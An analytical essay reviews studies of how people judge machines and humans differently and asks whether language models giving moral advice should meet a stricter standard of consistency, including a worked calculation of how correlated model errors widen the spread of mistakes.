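Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave 5,904 people in the United States short, otherwise identical stories about either a person or a machine. In one, a driver or a driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian. People saw the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally correct than the human driver's, and were more likely to say they would have done the same when the driver was human. In another, a politician or an algorithm takes a risk to try to save everyone from a tsunami. People considered the algorithm's action more harmful when the attempt failed, and still thought better of the politician when it succeeded.

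People sometimes judged humans more harshly than machines. They were harder on a cleaner who wiped the bathroom floor with an old national flag than on a robot that did the same. They were also harder on humans for biased hiring or promotion decisions, and gave humans more credit for correcting such a bias.

Hidalgo and colleagues explain most of these results with one principle, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. People excuse the driver because he meant no harm, but not the cleaner, who presumably recognized the flag. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) connects this principle with a trolley experiment by Malle and colleagues, in which people expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save four. That result may not be reliable, because when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people,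 the difference was small and not statistically significant.

Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that when a machine tries to save everyone and fails, people may see it as defective, whereas they would see a person who did the same as trying to do the right thing. People might react similarly to contradictory moral verdicts, and conclude that a chatbot is broken when they would have wondered what a friend meant.

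In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models share the tendency to blame machines. They wrote a new story, so that it could not have been in any model's training data. In the story, a car suddenly changes lanes, and either a human driver or a fully automated vehicle swerves to avoid it and kills a pedestrian. Two OpenAI models and 259 people in China rated the blame from 1 to 10 in November 2023.

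| | Blame for the human driver | Blame for the machine | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 3.05 |

GPT-4's gap was about twice as large as people's in points but five times as large in *d*, because its ratings varied little from one session to the next. GPT-4 blamed the machine exactly as much as people did. Its gap was wider only because it was more lenient towards the human driver, so "bias against machines" may be a misleading name for it.

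The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the question about the human case concerned only the driver, while the question about the machine concerned "the automated driving system and its manufacturer". A company that had years to design a car may deserve more blame than a driver who had a second to react. In another experiment, Chu and colleagues asked about the car without mentioning its manufacturer. GPT-3.5 rated the car less responsible than a human driver in all four stories, and GPT-4 did so in two. Mentioning the manufacturer cannot explain the whole human tendency, though, because Hidalgo and colleagues' participants held the driverless car more responsible in the same four stories when its manufacturer was not mentioned.

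Chu and colleagues leave open whether the harsher judgment is a prejudice. It could reflect sensible caution about an unfamiliar technology, or a fair expectation that an advanced machine should outperform a person with slow reflexes. It might also put useful pressure on companies to improve their products.

People's reactions to moral advice are more mixed. In the main part of *A moral Turing test*, 230 people read yes-or-no verdicts on dilemmas, each with a short justification. Human writers produced about half of these answers, and GPT-3.5 models produced the rest. Participants guessed the source of each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who or what had written them.

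This apparent prejudice may have another explanation, because the participants chose the labels themselves. Someone who finds an answer cold or wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it, in which case the disagreement causes the belief. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to label the same answers "human" or "AI" at random. When the researchers sorted the answers by their true source, people preferred the human answers on questions with no moral content, but the AI's answers on personal dilemmas such as Push. The preference for the AI's answers disappeared when the researchers had a model shorten them and add spelling mistakes.

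*Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (Penn Today, 2026) reports that people in a blind test preferred ChatGPT's ethical advice 59.6% of the time over that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, the *New York Times* "Ethicist" columnist. In another study, people who were reluctant to take advice from a chatbot became more accepting as they saw how good its reasoning was. Appiah attributed the result to the model being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". Either would make advice popular even if it were wrong.

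All these experiments measured blame, agreement or preference. None tested how consistent people think a machine should be, or whether they would forgive a contradiction in a person but not in a model. The clearest evidence of a stricter standard for consistency comes from researchers such as Oh and Demberg, who expect a robust model to change none of its answers.

### The idealised human

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, accuses critics of neural networks of anthropofabulation, which means comparing the networks with an inflated idea of people. Psychologists made the same mistake with animals. They tested children on a familiar adult's lap but had strangers test chimpanzees through Plexiglas, and they overlooked how much the setting might have helped the children.

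Buckner argues that critics who say neural networks need far more examples than people do are undercounting the human examples. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and her brain may replay the experience during sleep, so the fair count might be tens of thousands of examples rather than one. Critics also complain that networks cannot explain their decisions, but people's explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable. In experiments on *choice blindness*, people choose between options, and after a distraction the experimenter hands them one they did not choose. Most then explain why they picked it, often without noticing the switch.

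The same charge applies to critics who expect a model never to change a moral verdict, but Buckner addresses only whether networks process information in a fundamentally different way from people, and sets language models aside. Buckner also accepts that there may be "good reasons to demand more" of machines. An unfair comparison with people undermines a claim about what machines are like, but someone could still want a very consistent machine without making that comparison.

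Philosophers have had a similar dispute over whether algorithms must be more transparent than people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) think that regulators may be asking too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may be swayed in the first few seconds by an applicant's clothes and later give respectable financial reasons. We accept such reasons from officials without examining their brains, so Zerilli and colleagues argue that we should generally want the same kind of explanation from an algorithm, not an account of its inner workings. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that similarly attributes people's unease about algorithms to their mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide.

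Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. An automatic system that relied heavily on one sensor pushed the plane's nose down because the sensor malfunctioned and sent a false reading of the plane's angle. We could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. We would accept that kind of explanation from a pilot, but it leaves out the reliance on a single sensor, which an engineer needs to know about to prevent another crash. Engineers can often find such facts about software, but neuroscientists usually can't find the equivalent facts about a brain.

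Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign an algorithm more easily than a brain. This control makes us more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, so we have a default reason to hold algorithms to a higher standard. They accept that other considerations can outweigh this reason, for example if the higher standard would keep a powerful but opaque algorithm from producing a breakthrough.

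In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but defends a stricter standard for AI on other grounds. Hill argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved over a long time, are similar from person to person, and are fairly safe, while those in AI systems change quickly and differ from one system to the next. If new kinds of humans appeared whose minds were as varied and unpredictable, Hill would not entrust decisions to them either. The stricter standard would therefore apply to any class of decision-makers, human or machine, that lacked this stability, uniformity and safety.

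This argument applies well to moral consistency. The order of trolley cases nearly always shifts people's verdicts in the same direction, whereas Huang found biases in opposite directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Someone who learned to correct for one model's bias and applied the same correction to the other model would make that model's bias worse.

But the argument weakens as a model is tested more. A hospital can put the same case to a model a thousand times before relying on it, which no human adviser would tolerate. After enough tests, the hospital might know more about how the model's verdicts vary than about how its doctors' verdicts do. Hill's reasons therefore support a stricter standard more strongly for a new, untested model than for one with a long record, provided the company does not keep changing the model.

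Most recently, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that transparency matters less than whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. On this view, inconsistency is a serious problem. If a model persuasively justifies opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one justification is misleading, and a person who sees only that one can't tell.

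### When one model decides many cases

A popular model answers far more moral questions than any human adviser, so a single cause may lead to many mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 verdicts has a 20% chance of being wrong. We should expect 200 errors whoever decides, but the total may stray further from 200 if the errors have a common cause.

If a different person judges each case and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

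√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 13

The total will almost always be between 160 and 240. Now suppose that a single model judges every case, and that one flaw, with a 20% chance of being present, makes all its verdicts wrong. There will be either no errors or 1,000, and the standard deviation is

1,000 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 400

Most real situations lie somewhere between these extremes. If the errors in any two cases have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation for *n* cases with an error rate of *p* is

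√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 127 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 283 |
| 1 | 200 | 400 |

A correlation of just 0.01, which would be very hard to notice by comparing a few pairs of cases, more than triples the spread.

A wider spread is not automatically worse, because the expected harm is the same in each row if every error does the same amount of harm. Shared errors do more damage when people need a second opinion. If two human judges are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 4% of cases. A second run of the same model, with the same flaw, would repeat every error, so both runs would be wrong in 20% of cases, and their agreement would make the wrong answers look more trustworthy.

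One advantage of shared errors is that an auditor who finds the flaw in one case has found it in all of them, and the company can repair them together. Someone correcting a thousand people with different failings would have to find and treat each failing.

The extreme case also assumes that a model treats all users the same way, which is doubtful when they word their questions differently. Suppose the model is wrong only when a question uses one of five equally common wordings, and that 1,000 users each choose a wording independently. Each user then has a separate 20% chance of an error, and the standard deviation falls back to 13. In this case, the sensitivity to wording that critics complain of spreads the errors out.

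This protection disappears when an organisation writes the question once and reuses it. If a hospital puts all 1,000 cases into one template that happens to use the bad wording, every verdict is wrong. If ten hospitals handle 100 cases each and write their own templates independently, the standard deviation is about 126. If one template covers half the cases and individual users word the other half, it is about 200. These figures exaggerate the danger for most models, because poor wording usually reverses only close cases.

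Some biases would persist however the questions were worded. The six chatbots that Wynes, Shah and Milardović tested on climate policy shared much the same preference for existing rules, so a user who consulted a second chatbot would probably have encountered the same bias. A change in a company's software can also reach all its users at once. Himmelreich may have observed such a change when GPT-4o's answers to the trolley question shifted within nine days.

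People's errors are also correlated. Judges in one country study the same law and may share the same prejudices. If a health ministry sends every household a leaflet describing two programmes by how many people will die, Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that many people will favour the riskier one. The contrast between one model and many people is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who relies on it should measure it. Researchers could have pairs of users describe the same case to a model in their own words, count how often both receive the same wrong answer, and repeat the test with pairs of human advisers.

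### Retraining, steering and sanctions

Günther and Kasirzadeh's point about control is most convincing for faults that someone knows how to fix. Reflection and expertise did little to protect philosophers from order effects, whereas several models almost stopped favouring a particular answer letter when they reasoned before answering. An organisation can remove much of the remaining effect of option order by running each case in both orders. An organisation that knows this and does not do it has a weaker excuse than a court whose judges are subject to an influence that nobody can remove.

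Retraining is less precise. The omission bias and yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues found seem to have come from training meant to make the models behave well, so developers may be able to change a model without being able to improve it. In a passage that Hill quotes, Zerilli and colleagues compare compulsory software upgrades to the continuing education that professionals must complete. On that comparison, the same duty to improve applies in both cases, and only the effectiveness of the methods differs.

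The argument from control also concerns the responsibility of developers and the organisations that use their models, and gives them a reason to aim for greater consistency than people manage. It does not show that a model is worse than a person at recognising reasons, so it should not be part of a test of whether the model itself could be responsible.

Sensitivity to wording creates a different problem when the person asking wants a particular answer. Lawyers and pollsters also choose words to influence people, but a magistrate who heard five versions of the same request would notice, while a model given each version in a fresh session would not. If each new wording had an independent 20% chance of producing the answer a user wanted, at least one of five attempts would succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The user could then show others only the successful attempt.

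A chatbot's answers to different wordings of one case are not really independent, and in a clear case perhaps no wording would produce the answer a user wants. The danger is greatest in close cases, which people are also most likely to argue over. Two siblings who disagree about the care of an elderly parent could each word the question so that a chatbot takes their side, and each believe they had consulted an impartial adviser. A high standard of consistency makes sense for this use, though the siblings could also protect themselves by agreeing on the question before either asks it.

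Human judges can be held accountable for their decisions in ways that models cannot. A higher court can overturn a judge's rulings, her colleagues may think less of her, and in serious cases she can lose her post. A company can withdraw or retrain a model, but this does not punish the model in any obvious sense. If the prospect of punishment keeps people careful, we may need some other assurance before we rely on a model.

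The argument from punishment works better for bribery or laziness than for framing effects. Punishment deters people only from what they know they are doing, so the threat of a penalty would hardly have led the Israeli parole board members to correct for a pattern they had not noticed. Courts can also penalise the company behind a model, and the public may expect something like this. Hidalgo and colleagues found that when an advertisement caused outrage, participants placed more of the responsibility on the company if an AI system had designed it than if a human marketer had.

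These reasons justify a stricter standard for some uses of a model and not others. A benefits office that runs every claim through a model using one template should demand more consistency from it than from any single caseworker, especially if claimants have no independent appeal. Someone who asks a chatbot how to apologise to a neighbour, and will also ask her sister, doesn't have these reasons to demand more consistency. Whether the model is a responsible agent is a separate question in both cases.

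A standard can also be so strict that it harms the people it is meant to protect. Hidalgo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool that is imperfect but more accurate than doctors, which the public might reject because its failures attract more attention. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 200 of every 1,000 patients and a tool misdiagnoses 100. A hospital that refuses to use the tool until it misdiagnoses only 50 accepts 100 extra misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients while it waits. The risk of shared errors might justify waiting, but the hospital would have to show that this risk outweighs the extra misdiagnoses.

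### Consistent and wrong

Making a judge more consistent does not always make her more accurate. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, a model gives the right verdict under one wording and the wrong verdict under another. If users choose each wording half the time, half of the model's answers are wrong. A developer then retrains the model to give the same verdict under both wordings. If the retrained model gives the right verdict in 60 cases, the error rate falls to 40%, but if it does so in only 40, the error rate rises to 60%. The flip rate falls from 100% to zero either way, so both outcomes would count as complete success in a report that measured only consistency.

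*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) questions whether developers should try to remove such biases at all. Some may be useful. A doctor who knows the alternatives may mention a treatment's 90% survival rate rather than its 10% death rate to reassure a patient who is deciding. A patient who responds to the doctor's tone could be picking up information that isn't in the numbers.

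Dentella and colleagues also argue that correcting a bias requires a moral choice. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one other person instead. If its software is biased towards inaction, the car will carry on. Correcting the bias means deciding that the car should turn, and many people who reject killing one person to save more would dispute that. Dentella and colleagues conclude that a model without biases would still not be neutral, and they worry that calling it unbiased will encourage people to trust it too much.

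This argument is persuasive about omission bias, which some philosophers would defend as a moral principle. Dentella and colleagues extend it to biases found only in models, including the yes-no bias, where it is weaker. It is hard to think of a situation in which an adviser's preference for the word "no" helps anyone. A developer could also remove this bias without taking a side on any dilemma, by training the model to answer yes-no questions in line with its own ratings of the actions. Those ratings would still contain the moral assumptions they had before.

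Dentella and colleagues also point out that companies offer the same models to almost the whole world, while a habit of thought can be more useful to some people than to others, depending on their age, culture or circumstances. Suppose four out of five wordings of a question lead a model to the wrong verdict. One user in five still gets the right one and may tell the others. If the developer makes the model consistent by adopting its most common verdict, every user gets the same wrong verdict.

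On questions that divide thoughtful people, there may be no single verdict that a developer should build into a model. The model could instead raise the same considerations each time. If one person who is afraid of being selfish and another who is exhausted both ask whether to move a parent into a care home, the model could describe the same risks and duties to each, whichever way they end up leaning.
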